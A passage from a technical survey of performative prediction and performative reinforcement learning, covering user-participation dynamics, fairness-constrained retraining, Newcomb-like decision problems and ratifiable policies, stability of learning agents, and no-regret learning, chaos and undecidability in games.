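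Raab's dissertation applies the same idea to a service whose users can leave. For example, a video site may have several groups of users, such as fans of different genres. The quality of the recommendations for group g is q_g, which Raab writes as a negative loss. The share of the group that uses the site, ρ_g, rises with q_g. The site's goal is to maximize the sum of q_gρ_g over all groups, but better recommendations for one group may mean worse ones for another.

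Raab assumes that the site always chooses from the same set of quality combinations. This assumption is reasonable if the people who leave a group resemble those who stay. It fails if, for example, the members with unusual tastes leave first, because the rest are then easier to please. Raab also assumes that the set is convex, because the site can randomise between any two policies.

Raab's illustration has two groups, and the site can choose any qualities with q₁² + q₂² ≤ 1. The share of a group that takes part is ρ = 1/(1 + e^(−20(q − 0.62))), which is half at a quality of 0.62 and changes steeply around that point. The best policy gives each group a quality of 0.71, so about 85% of each group takes part and the total is 1.20.

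Suppose instead that the site starts with slightly better service for group 1 and fully retrains each round for its current users.

| Round | Quality, group 1 | Quality, group 2 | Participation, group 1 | Participation, group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 93% | 70% | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 97% | 40% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 0% | 1.00 |

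Before the first retraining, the site's data predict that the total will rise slightly, from 1.159 to 1.162. Instead it drops to 1.02 because many members of group 2 leave. The site ends up serving only group 1, with a total well below the 1.20 it could have had.

Raab explains this geometrically, with the qualities as one arrow and the participation rates as another. The total is their dot product, which is large when both arrows are long and point the same way. Retraining turns the quality arrow towards the participation arrow, but the participation arrow then turns further in the same direction. The arrows eventually line up, as they would have under equal service, but the participation arrow has shrunk from a length of 1.20 to 1.00.

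### Counting the response in each step

The remedy is to choose each policy adjustment by also counting the users it would cause to join or leave. At the start of the table, under ordinary retraining, a small improvement has a value of 0.93 per unit for group 1 and 0.70 for group 2, the shares of each group already using the site. If the site also counts the people the improvement would attract, the values become 1.9 and 3.5, so improving the policy for group 2 becomes the better choice.

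*Fair Participation via Sequential Policies* (Raab, Boczar and colleagues, 2024) adds a requirement that the groups take part at similar rates. A policy is acceptable when V ≤ 0, where V is the variance of the participation rates minus the largest variance the site will tolerate. Ordinary retraining cannot optimize for this because it treats participation as fixed, so V appears to be the same for every policy.

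Their method, constrained projected gradient, chooses the next policy θ_{t+1} as the permitted θ that minimises

⟨θ, ∇L_t⟩ + ‖θ − θ_t‖²/(2η), subject to ⟨θ − θ_t, −∇V_t⟩ ≥ αV_t

The angle brackets denote a dot product. ∇L_t and ∇V_t are the gradients of the total loss and of V at the current policy, and both include the effect of the users' response. Without the constraint, this would be ordinary gradient descent with step size η. While V is positive, the constraint requires each step to reduce it by at least a fraction α, as estimated from the current gradient. If V is 0.02 and α is 0.1, the estimated reduction must be at least 0.002. Once V is negative, a step may raise it, but only by an estimated tenth of its distance from zero.

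Raab and colleagues proved that with small enough steps this process converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint and is locally optimal, so no small permitted change would improve it. The proof assumes that an acceptable policy exists, that each step's constraint can be met, and that V has no flat spots except at its lowest value. At any other flat spot, the method could get stuck while the policy was still unfair.

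The site also needs to estimate both slopes, which it could do with A/B tests that give random samples of users slightly different versions of the service. For example, raising group 2's quality from 0.66 to 0.67 for one sample would raise that sample's participation from about 70% to 74%. But this works only if people respond to the version they get. In the trial of careful and aggressive driving styles, other drivers could not do this.

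### Tests with simulated users

Raab and colleagues tried the method on prediction tasks built from real data. One task used 2018 census records from Alabama to predict income, with people above and below an income threshold as the two groups, and another version split people into three income groups. The third task used film ratings from MovieLens to predict from users' age, occupation and gender whether they had a stronger than usual preference for mystery over adventure films. Its aim was equal participation by men and women.

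For each task, the researchers trained 100 classifiers that gave different weights to the groups, then recorded each one's accuracy for every group. These results and the mixtures between them formed the set of available policies. The researchers invented the participation curves rather than measuring whether real users stayed.

The researchers compared three methods over 30 steps. One took gradient steps for current users, another included users' response in the loss but ignored the fairness constraint, and the third was constrained projected gradient. The third method reached an acceptable local optimum in every experiment, while the other two rarely did. In the two-group income task, optimising for current users led to the greatest disparity. In the film task, the other two methods lowered the loss but made participation less equal, even though one of them correctly predicted how users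 would respond.

These tests show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not how often it would work in practice, because the researchers chose starting points, participation curves and tolerances to produce a variety of outcomes. The runs also had no random noise. Raab and colleagues warn that noisy estimates of the slopes could temporarily increase both loss and disparity, and that a policy may stay unfair for many steps before it converges. In the task with three income groups, their method increased disparity for a while, which they attribute to large early steps.

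### Searching for an optimum

A developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once on current data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that optimality is harder to check, because the developer generally cannot tell from one model's data how people would respond to another.

One approach is to deploy slight variations of a model and move towards those that do better. This leads to the optimum if the performative risk is convex, with a single valley. Miller and colleagues proved that it is convex when ρ is at most 1/2, provided that the data from an average of two models never give a higher loss than a mixture of the two models' data. Retraining converges for ρ up to twice that limit. For some kinds of response, the risk is convex however strong the response is, but for the bus company, where ρ = 0.75, it is not convex.

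Even in the convex case, this kind of search needs roughly d²/Δ² samples to come within Δ of the lowest risk, where d is the number of parameters. With 10 parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is about a million. If the response is linear, Miller and colleagues can reduce this to about d/Δ, or a thousand, with a two-stage method. They first deploy randomly chosen models and fit a line to the resulting shifts in the data, then calculate the optimum offline. The bank could do this with forecasts of 0 and 1, which produce average defaults of 1 and 1.5, enough to recover the rule 1 + 0.5θ and find the optimum. In a credit-scoring simulation, the two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while the search by small variations had not fully converged after a million. However, if the assumed form of the response is wrong, more data will not remove the error.

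When the risk has many local minima, the developer has to explore more widely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that rules out some models without deploying them. It calculates an untried model's loss on existing data, then uses the sensitivity to bound how much the response could lower that loss. If the lowest loss the bound allows is still higher than a known model's risk, the developer can skip the untried model. Exploration is still slow in the worst case. With 10 parameters, halving the bound on the average excess loss takes about 4,000 times as many deployments.

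No method is likely to be fast in every case. When people alter their features to get a better classification, finding the best classifier is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that even finding a classifier that can't be improved by changing any single label is PLS-hard. PLS is a class of local search problems, and nobody knows an algorithm that is fast for all of them.

Other methods rely on knowing more about the response. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) shows how to estimate performative risk from the original data alone when the response has a known linear form. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) adds a penalty so that retraining settles at the optimum. A penalty of 0.5θ would take the bank's forecast from 2 to 1.5, 1.25 and eventually the optimum of 1, but the bank would have to know the response to choose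 that penalty.

Changing what the model predicts can also help. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers forecasts of what would happen under each possible action, such as the traffic if a city opens an extra lane and if it does not. Suppose the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action, every action has some chance of being chosen, and the scoring rule gives the best expected score only to the true probabilities. A single round of retraining then produces a model that is both stable and optimal. "Optimal" here means the forecasts are accurate, and the city may still choose the worse action.

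### What the loss leaves out

The bank's optimum reduces defaults only because the loss includes them. If the loss measures accuracy alone, the optimum can be worse for people than the stable model. An example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here to exam forecasts, shows how. Without any forecast, 60% of one group of pupils would pass and 40% of another. The model forecasts pass rates of 50% plus θ for the stronger group and 50% minus θ for the weaker one. Pupils respond to the forecasts, which raises the stronger group's pass rate by a quarter of θ and lowers the weaker group's by the same amount.

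The stable model forecasts pass rates of 63.3% and 36.7%, and both forecasts come true. The optimal model forecasts 70% and 30%, although 65% and 35% actually pass. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.230 instead of 0.232, because results are easier to predict when pass rates are further from 50%. The optimal model gains this accuracy by making more of the weaker pupils fail. Under performative risk, this counts as an improvement like any other, and so would lowering the loss by changing what people want.

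A loss can also leave out the costs that people bear when they respond. Suppose that loan applicants with true scores of at least 5 would repay and the rest would not, and that anyone will pay to inflate their score by up to 2 points if that secures a loan. With a cutoff of 5, the bank lends to everyone whose true score is at least 3. A cutoff of 7 separates the two groups perfectly, so it minimizes a loss that counts wrong decisions. But creditworthy applicants with true scores between 5 and 7 then have to pay to inflate them, and the bank's loss does not include that expense.

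## What changes when the agent acts over many steps?

A forecast affects only the data that come back, but an agent that acts over many steps also affects which situations it will face next. A responsive environment can therefore change both the rewards for the agent's actions and the situations they lead to. For instance, drivers who cut in front of a timid self-driving car slow it down and may also leave it stuck in a lane it would not have chosen.

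Bell and colleagues define Newcomb-like decision processes, in which the next state T(s, a, π) and the reward R(s, a, s′, π) depend on the policy π as well as on the state s and the action a. The reward also depends on the next state s′. The response to the policy need not be rational, so the model also covers drivers who misjudge the car.

### Newcomb's problem

The name comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, someone who can predict its policy puts the million in the opaque box if they expect one-boxing and leaves the box empty otherwise.

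In Bell and colleagues' version, the transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box is worth 10. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| p | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
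| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to one-box every time (p = 1), but two-boxing earns 5 more at every fixed p. Some learners keep a running estimate of what each action earns, called the action's Q-value, and increasingly choose the action with the higher estimate. If such a learner starts at p = 0.9, two-boxing earns 14 and one-boxing earns 9, so it two-boxes more often. As p falls, both estimates fall, but two-boxing stays ahead by 5. The learner can settle only at p = 0, where it earns half of what it would earn at p = 1.

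The self-driving car that learned to yield was in the same position, since yielding always paid more but being known to yield paid less.

### Why a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent is following that policy. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not. Bell and colleagues proved that any policy a learner of this kind converges to is ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting.

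The proof requires that the probability of the learner choosing an action with the highest Q-value, or very nearly the highest, approaches 1. It also requires that the Q-values become accurate if the policy settles, which generally means the learner must keep trying every action. Suppose the policy settles on π. The Q-values then approach what each action earns under π. If the learner kept choosing an inferior action, a better action would eventually have a higher Q-value and the learner would switch to it, so the policy would not have settled.

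A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that the actions it keeps taking are equally good. Always one-boxing meets this condition because it involves only one action. A learner could therefore stay with the best policy because it never found out what two-boxing earns. But stopping exploration does not always keep a learner at the best policy. Suppose action *a* has probability p and earns 1 − 100(p − 0.5)², while action *b* always earns 1 less than *a*. The best policy has p = 0.505, so a learner following it keeps taking both actions. It will learn that *a* is better and move away from the best policy.

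If rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists. The proof assigns to each policy π the set of all policies that use only the best actions under π. This set is convex because any mixture of best actions is also best. Continuity ensures that an action that is best under policies arbitrarily close to π is also best under π. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set, which makes it ratifiable. Bell and colleagues think continuity is often realistic, since an observer who estimates the agent's probabilities by sampling its behaviour will respond continuously to them.

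### Learners that never settle

In another old puzzle, Death in Damascus, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death can predict its policy and has already gone to the city where he expects to find it. If survival is worth 10 and the agent stays with probability p, staying earns 10(1 − p) on average and fleeing earns 10p. These are equal only at p = 1/2, so that is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, earning 5 on average.

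An ε-greedy learner, a common type, takes the action with the highest Q-value except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when it explores. It never mixes the two actions equally, so it cannot converge. With ε = 0.01, it earns about 0.2 per round because Death nearly always finds it.

A softmax learner can do better, because its probabilities rise smoothly with the Q-values. It favours the higher value more strongly as its "temperature" setting is lowered over time. Bell and colleagues tested one in a version where meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5, so the best policy flees two thirds of the time. The learner reliably found that policy as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

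Bell and colleagues proved that even a slowly cooling softmax learner almost surely never converges in their Repellor Problem, which has three actions arranged in a circle. Each action's reward is the probability of the next action in the circle, plus a bonus that peaks near equal mixing and is higher for more common actions. Equal mixing is the only ratifiable policy, and its expected reward is about 2.03. But at probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the actions' rewards are about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01, so the learner makes the first action even more common. The bonus vanishes once any probability falls below 1/4, and no policy there has an expected reward above 1/3.

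The same thing may happen in less contrived cases. In one simulation by Bell and colleagues, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who follows the agent's own policy. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw, while the only ratifiable policy, playing each move a third of the time, averages −3. In five runs, an ε-greedy learner switched between the three moves in longer and longer cycles. They conjecture that even the overall frequency of each move never settles.

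### Retraining a policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory of performative prediction to agents that act over many steps. Deploying a policy π produces an MDP, M(π), whose rewards and transitions depend on π. Let V_π(π′) be the value of running policy π′ in M(π). A policy π is performatively stable if no policy π′ has a higher value in M(π), and performatively optimal if it has the highest V_π(π) of all policies.

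A policy that is ratifiable in every state is performatively stable, because a policy in a fixed MDP is optimal if it always takes the best action given how it will act later. Conversely, a stable policy is ratifiable in every state it reaches.

Mandal and colleagues analyse retraining through the occupancy measure d(s, a), the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. With γ = 0.9, these counts sum to 10. The value of a policy is its counts multiplied by the rewards and added up, so retraining means choosing the best possible set of counts. But the counts must be consistent with the transitions:

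visits to s = starts in s + γ × arrivals in s from all states

A change in rewards alters how good each set of counts is, but a change in transitions also alters which sets are possible. The convergence proof for prediction compared the best models for two datasets within one fixed set of models, whereas here the set of possible counts can change. Mandal and colleagues solve this by working with the dual, an equivalent problem that assigns a number to each state and has no constraints that change with the transitions.

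They also subtract a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared counts. With S states, they proved that retraining converges to a policy that is stable under the penalised objective if

λ > 12S^{3/2}(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

where ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions to the counts. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must be nearly 2 million. If the transitions did not respond at all, about 76,000 would be enough. Either penalty would swamp the rewards, whose discounted total is at most 10 if each is at most 1, and the learner would mainly spread its visits evenly.

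Smaller penalties can work in practice. In Mandal and colleagues' simulation, one agent steers a figure across a grid while others can override its moves by giving up some reward. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the others responded smoothly, but not when they switched abruptly between choices. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result to problems with many states, if the MDP has a linear structure.

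### When the environment adjusts gradually

In these results, the environment responds fully before the learner retrains. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the new MDP depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. If the learner keeps the same policy, the MDP approaches a limit. A policy is stable if it is best for the limiting MDP it produces.

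A learner can handle the delay by waiting several rounds before retraining. If each round removes 10% of the remaining difference from the limit, 44 rounds bring it below 1% of its initial size. Rank and colleagues show that waiting before each update reduces the number of retrainings needed. It also allows a smaller penalty when the environment depends strongly on its past but only weakly on the current policy. However, the total number of rounds may be higher, and a learner that retrains only on the last round's data makes no use of the data collected while waiting.

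Their own method keeps data from every round of the wait but takes more from later rounds, for example 100, 110 and 121 samples from three successive rounds. In a similar grid simulation, repeated 20 times, it settled fastest whether the other agent responded slowly or quickly. The researchers measured how far each run was from its own final behaviour, which shows how quickly a method settled but not how good its final policy was.

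### Mixtures of policies and two kinds of stability

In prediction, a learner that draws its model from a suitable mixture can be stable under any response if the loss is convex. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that this result fails for agents that act over many steps, though a weaker form of stability still holds.

As in prediction, the environment responds to the policy π drawn from the mixture, not to the mixture as a whole. (The distinction matters in Death in Damascus. An agent that picks a city by coin toss and then adopts the policy of always going there will meet Death every time, while one whose policy is itself to toss a coin survives half the time.)

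Mandal tests a mixture by comparing it with a rival policy π′ that runs in each environment the mixture brings about. The environments do not respond to the rival. The global gap is the amount by which the best rival beats the mixture on average, and a mixture is globally stable if this gap is zero.

A standard formula breaks the rival's advantage in any one environment into contributions from each state:

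V_π(π′) − V_π(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the sum over states s of d^{π′}(s) × g(s)

Here g(s) is the gain from taking one action from π′ in state s and then returning to π. The weight d^{π′}(s) is the share of discounted time spent in s under the rival policy π′. To define the local gap, Mandal replaces this weight with d^π(s), the same share under the deployed policy π. The local gap therefore measures whether a slight shift from π towards π′ would help, whereas the global gap measures whether switching to π′ entirely would help.

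For a single policy that visits every state, a gap of zero on one measure implies a gap of zero on the other. If no change of action helps in any state, no rival policy can do better. For a mixture, a change in one state may help in some environments and hurt in others, so its overall effect depends on the weights.

### Local stability under any response

A learner can always reach a mixture with a small local gap. Mandal's learner runs the Hedge algorithm separately in each state. After each deployment, it multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × w(s) × Q(s, a)), where η is a step size and w(s) is the share of time it spent in state s. If η = 1, w(s) = 0.1 and two actions have Q-values of 5 and 4, the odds of choosing the better one rise by about 10%.

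Hedge is a no-regret algorithm, and the local gap depends only on the regret at each state for the payoffs w(s)Q(s, a), so the learner needs no assumption about how the environment responds. After T deployments, an equal mixture of all the policies it has used has a local gap of at most

1/(1 − γ)² × √(S ln A/(2T))

where A is the number of actions. This shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. With 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, bringing the bound below 1, when values can be as high as 10, takes about 69,000 deployments.

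The learner also needs its Q-values. Mandal shows how to estimate them from sample runs in the environment that the deployed policy produced. Some of these runs must start from a state and action the learner chooses. A simulator allows this, but a company cannot easily put real drivers back into the same situation to try another manoeuvre.

### The survival chain

Mandal used the AI model Fable 5 to construct an example in which every mixture has a large global gap. An agent must survive a series of stages and earns rewards only after the last one. At each stage it chooses between two actions. In one version of the environment, action 1 is always safe, and in the other action 2 is. The environment takes whichever version is worse for the deployed policy.

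Suppose there are 10 stages and the agent survives the unsafe action 80% of the time. A policy that chooses each action half the time survives each stage with probability 0.9, and all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. No policy can do better, because one that favours either action will be in the version of the environment where the other action is safe.

Suppose one rival always takes action 1 and another always takes action 2. In either version, one rival is certain to survive and the other survives with probability 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11, so their survival probabilities average 0.55. Therefore, whatever mixture the learner deploys, at least one rival survives with a probability of at least 0.55 on average, compared with at most 0.35 for the mixture. Neither training nor randomisation can close this gap.

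The learner can still make the local gap arbitrarily close to zero by alternating between two policies, one that takes action 1 slightly more than half the time and one that takes it slightly less. It then meets each version half the time, so at any single stage it survives either action 90% of the time on average, and changing one choice gains almost nothing.

The two measures disagree because surviving early stages makes later choices matter more. The rival that always takes action 1 is certain to reach the tenth stage in the version that suits it, but gets there only 13% of the time in the other. The global gap weights the rival's late gains and losses by how often it reaches those stages. The local gap weights them equally because the deployed policies reach the tenth stage equally often in both versions. With only one stage, the rivals average 0.9, the same as the mixture, and the two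 measures agree.

This is also why changing transitions are harder to handle than changing rewards. If only the rewards respond, a given rival visits each state equally often in every environment. Low regret in each state then adds up to low regret overall, and the learner achieves global stability. If the transitions respond too, the rival may spend more time in certain states just when its choices there earn more reward. Mandal cites earlier results showing that achieving low regret with arbitrarily changing transitions is computationally hard in general, and that with limited feedback it can require an impractical amount of data.

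### An error floor for global stability

Mandal obtains a partial guarantee by assuming a bounded transition range. Whatever the policy, the transition probabilities must stay within ε_P of some fixed reference probabilities, measured by summing the absolute differences over all possible next states. If an action succeeds with a probability between 0.48 and 0.52 and otherwise fails, the reference probability of success can be 0.5, and ε_P is 0.02 for success plus 0.02 for failure, or 0.04. Within that range, the transition probabilities can jump abruptly as the policy changes, which a sensitivity bound would forbid. Rewards can respond to the policy in any way.

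With a version of Hedge that leaves out the weights w(s), the global gap is then at most

1/(1 − γ)² × √(ln A/(2T)) + γε_P/(1 − γ)³

The first term shrinks with more deployments but the second does not, so the second sets an error floor. For ε_P = 0.04 and γ = 0.5, the floor is 0.16, while values can be as high as 2. For γ = 0.9, the floor is 36, but values cannot exceed 10, so the guarantee is uninformative. At this γ, it becomes informative only when ε_P is below about 0.011, where a success probability can move by only about half a percentage point in either direction. The guarantee is therefore most useful for agents with short horizons.

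In a two-stage survival chain, every mixture has a global gap of at least γ²ε_P²/(16(1 − γ)), however much data the learner has. For γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.04, this lower bound is only about 0.0008.

Mandal also proves a higher lower bound of γε_P/(8(1 − γ)), or 0.045 in the same case, and concludes that a floor proportional to ε_P is unavoidable for a learner that sees only its own trajectories. But the theorem covers only learners that have seen at most K/(24ε_P²) trajectories, where K is the number of actions and must be at least 20. For K = 20, the limit is about 520 trajectories. In the example used in the proof, one hidden action succeeds slightly more often than the rest when the policy uses it less than half the time, and slightly less often when the policy uses it at least half the time. A learner with too little data cannot find that action, but one that had found it could bring the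 gap arbitrarily close to zero by alternating between using it exactly half the time and just under half. So it remains open whether more data would let a learner get below 0.045 in general.

### Aiming for the best policy

A stable policy may be a poor one, as two-boxing is in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues note that a learner could avoid settling on such a policy by assigning values to whole policies instead of actions. Deploying p = 0.6 earns 8 and deploying p = 0.4 earns 7, so a learner that compared the two would move towards one-boxing.

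*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. The learner applies a small random change to its policy, and separately the opposite change, then evaluates each resulting policy in the environment that policy produces. It repeats this for many random changes, uses the differences in value to estimate which direction increases the value, and takes a small step in that direction. It also keeps every action's probability above a minimum, because the slope can become infinite as a probability approaches zero.

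In general, such a search could stop at a local optimum. Chen and Huang rule this out under four conditions:

- A small change in the policy causes only a proportionately small change in rewards and transitions.
- The rate of that change also varies smoothly, so the response has no kinks.
- The agent spends at least some minimum share of its time in every state, whatever its policy.
- The objective includes a bonus for randomness in the policy, and this bonus outweighs the environment's response.

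Any policy that no small change can improve is then optimal, and the learner gets within Δ of the highest value after roughly 1/Δ⁴ policy evaluations. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many evaluations. The value being maximized includes the bonus, so the optimal policy can be more random than the one that earns the most reward. If transitions respond too strongly to the policy, no bonus is large enough for these results to hold.

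Chen and Huang compared their method with retraining in a simulation with 5 states and 4 actions, where each action's reward equals the probability that the policy gives it. Choosing the actions with equal probability earns 0.25 per step, while always choosing the same action in a given state would earn 1. Retraining started at the equal-probability policy and stayed there because that policy is stable. The new method found much better policies but used about 800,000 policy evaluations. The fourth condition does not hold in this simulation, because the bonus contributes at most 2 in Chen and Huang's formula and the reward response alone contributes at least 80,000 against it. The method can therefore work where the theorem offers no guarantee, but one small simulation cannot show how often it does.

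### Infra-Bayesian agents

Another approach is to choose policies by their worst case. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the world and maximises its average reward. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities, and it chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind for simple problems with a single state.

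The agent was tested on Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, a transparent box worth 1 and an opaque box worth 10 when full. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 2. One-boxing is better whenever the accuracy is above 55%, and the agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. It also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

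The researchers gave the agent the full payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not have to learn them. Because the agent had no uncertainty about the rules, the worst-case principle did not affect its choices. It succeeded because it scored whole policies and included the predictor's response in each score. A Bayesian agent that did the same would have made the same choices.

The worst-case principle did matter in a test where the environment did not respond to the policy. The agent chose between two levers, one of which gave a reward more often. In risky worlds, that lever also carried a small chance of a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, its median regret was about 610, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were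 safe, the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding the better lever, and its median regret was about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

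## What happens when the environment consists of other learners?

A distribution map always gives the same response to the same policy, but another learner's response changes as it learns. The two agents adapt to each other at the same time.

The usual approach is to treat all the learners as one dynamical system. Its state is the list of the learners' current policies, and its update rule applies all their learning rules at once.

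### Two learners that circle each other

Suppose one player chooses a number x to maximize the product xy, and another chooses a number y to minimize it. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0, because at any other point at least one player could do better by changing its number.

Let both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time. The first adds 0.1y to x, and the second subtracts 0.1x from y. The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

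(x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, so after 100 steps they are about 1.64 times as far away as when they started. Each player's step would have helped that player if the other had not moved.

Smaller steps reduce the drift. A thousand steps of 0.01 increase the distance by only 5%. In continuous time, x changes at the rate y and y changes at the rate −x. Then x² + y² changes at the rate 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance.

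Their averages do converge. Since x changes at the rate y, the average of y up to time T is (x(T) − x(0))/T. This tends to zero because x stays on the circle, and the same argument works for the average of x.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

*What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) analyses follow-the-regularized-leader, the main family of no-regret methods for games, in continuous time. Each player adds up what every action would have earned so far, then chooses the mix of actions with the highest total after subtracting a penalty, which usually favours even mixes. A player's regret never exceeds the range of the penalty, however the others behave. With two actions and the penalty that gives the Hedge algorithm, this limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the average regret after 100 units of time is at most 0.007.

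If all players have low average regret, the observed frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the players' actions under which no player would gain by switching in advance to one fixed action. The convergence follows from the definition of regret, which measures how much a player would have gained from that switch, given what the other players actually did.

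The players' strategies need not settle. In the coordination game with habits *a* and *b*, suppose both players follow *a* one day and *b* the next. Each earns 1.5 a day on average. Always following *a* would have earned 1, and always following *b* would have earned 0.5, so neither player has any regret, even though both change their behaviour every day.

Low regret also doesn't imply a good outcome. Both players could follow *b* forever and earn 1 each instead of 2. In the driving game, yielding is always the car's best response, so low regret on both sides leads to the Nash equilibrium, where the car earns less than it would by committing to hold its line. Regret takes the others' actual moves as given, so it leaves out how they would have responded to a different action.

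### Chaos on two roads

Suppose commuters choose each day between a wide road and a narrow one. If the volume of traffic is N and a share x takes the wide road, the delay is 0.3Nx on the wide road and 0.7N(1 − x) on the narrow one. The delays are equal at the Nash equilibrium, x = 0.7. Commuters learn with the Hedge algorithm, so each day the odds of taking the wide road change by a factor of exp(−N(x − 0.7)).

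| Traffic N | Share on the wide road, day by day |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50%, 73%, 69.9%, 70.0%, … |
| 20 | 50%, 98%, 16%, 99.99%, 96%, 12%, 99.99%, … |

When traffic is heavy, commuters all overreact to the previous day's delays. If 50% of them start on the wide road, its share settles into a three-day cycle of about 99.99%, 97% and 13%. This cycle is orderly, but Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a system of this kind with a three-step cycle must also contain chaos, meaning that it has infinitely many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again.

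Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) proved in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* that in two-road games with linear delays, any fixed learning rate leads to chaos once the traffic or the scale of delays is large enough, unless the game is fully symmetric. The same game can have both a stable Nash equilibrium and chaos, and where the commuters start determines which one they reach.

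They also proved that the average share on each road converges to the exact equilibrium. In the example, the logarithm of the odds changes by −N(x − 0.7) each day. Since the odds stay within limits, the daily deviations from 0.7 must average to zero in the long run. But the average delay over the three-day cycle is about 7.5, compared with 4.2 at equilibrium. A city that checked only the average traffic on each road would not notice the extra delay.

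Agents that act over many steps can behave in the same way. In *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019) studied three standard reinforcement learning algorithms in small environments with two agents, two actions and two states. Learning reached a fixed point, a cycle or chaos, depending on the case. The researchers assumed that agents gather unlimited experience between updates, which removes random noise, so the chaos came from the learning itself.

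### How far anyone can predict the outcome

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proved that in some games no learning rule can always find a Nash equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this result is narrower than it sounds, because the game in the proof depends on numerical coincidences that almost all games lack, and the proof uses a very demanding definition of convergence. Under weaker definitions, the trivial rule of picking one Nash equilibrium and moving straight toward it works in every game.

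Computing even one step of the trivial rule is as hard as finding the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that always converges to a Nash equilibrium must have steps that are slow to compute, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. The conjecture is open, and it does not follow from the hardness of finding equilibria alone, because a rule with easy steps might need exponentially many of them.

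There is also a limit on predicting how learners will behave. In replicator dynamics, the continuous-time form of Hedge, an action's probability grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves that replicator dynamics in a two-player game can simulate any computer program. The proof takes a known system of polynomial equations that can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that runs any program, and translates it exactly into the learning dynamics of a larger game. The program's input determines the starting probabilities, and the program halts if and only if play enters a certain region.

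No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt. It follows that no algorithm can decide for every game and starting point whether play will ever reach a given region. Andrade and colleagues note that this includes whether play will get close to an equilibrium. A simulation can show that play has reached the region, but if it hasn't yet, no general method can determine whether it ever will.

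The theorem uses a specially constructed game, continuous time and exact starting probabilities. For learning in discrete steps, Andrade and colleagues proved only that Hedge can simulate machines with bounded resources. The result therefore rules out a universal test for where learners will end up, but it doesn't rule out analyzing a particular game.

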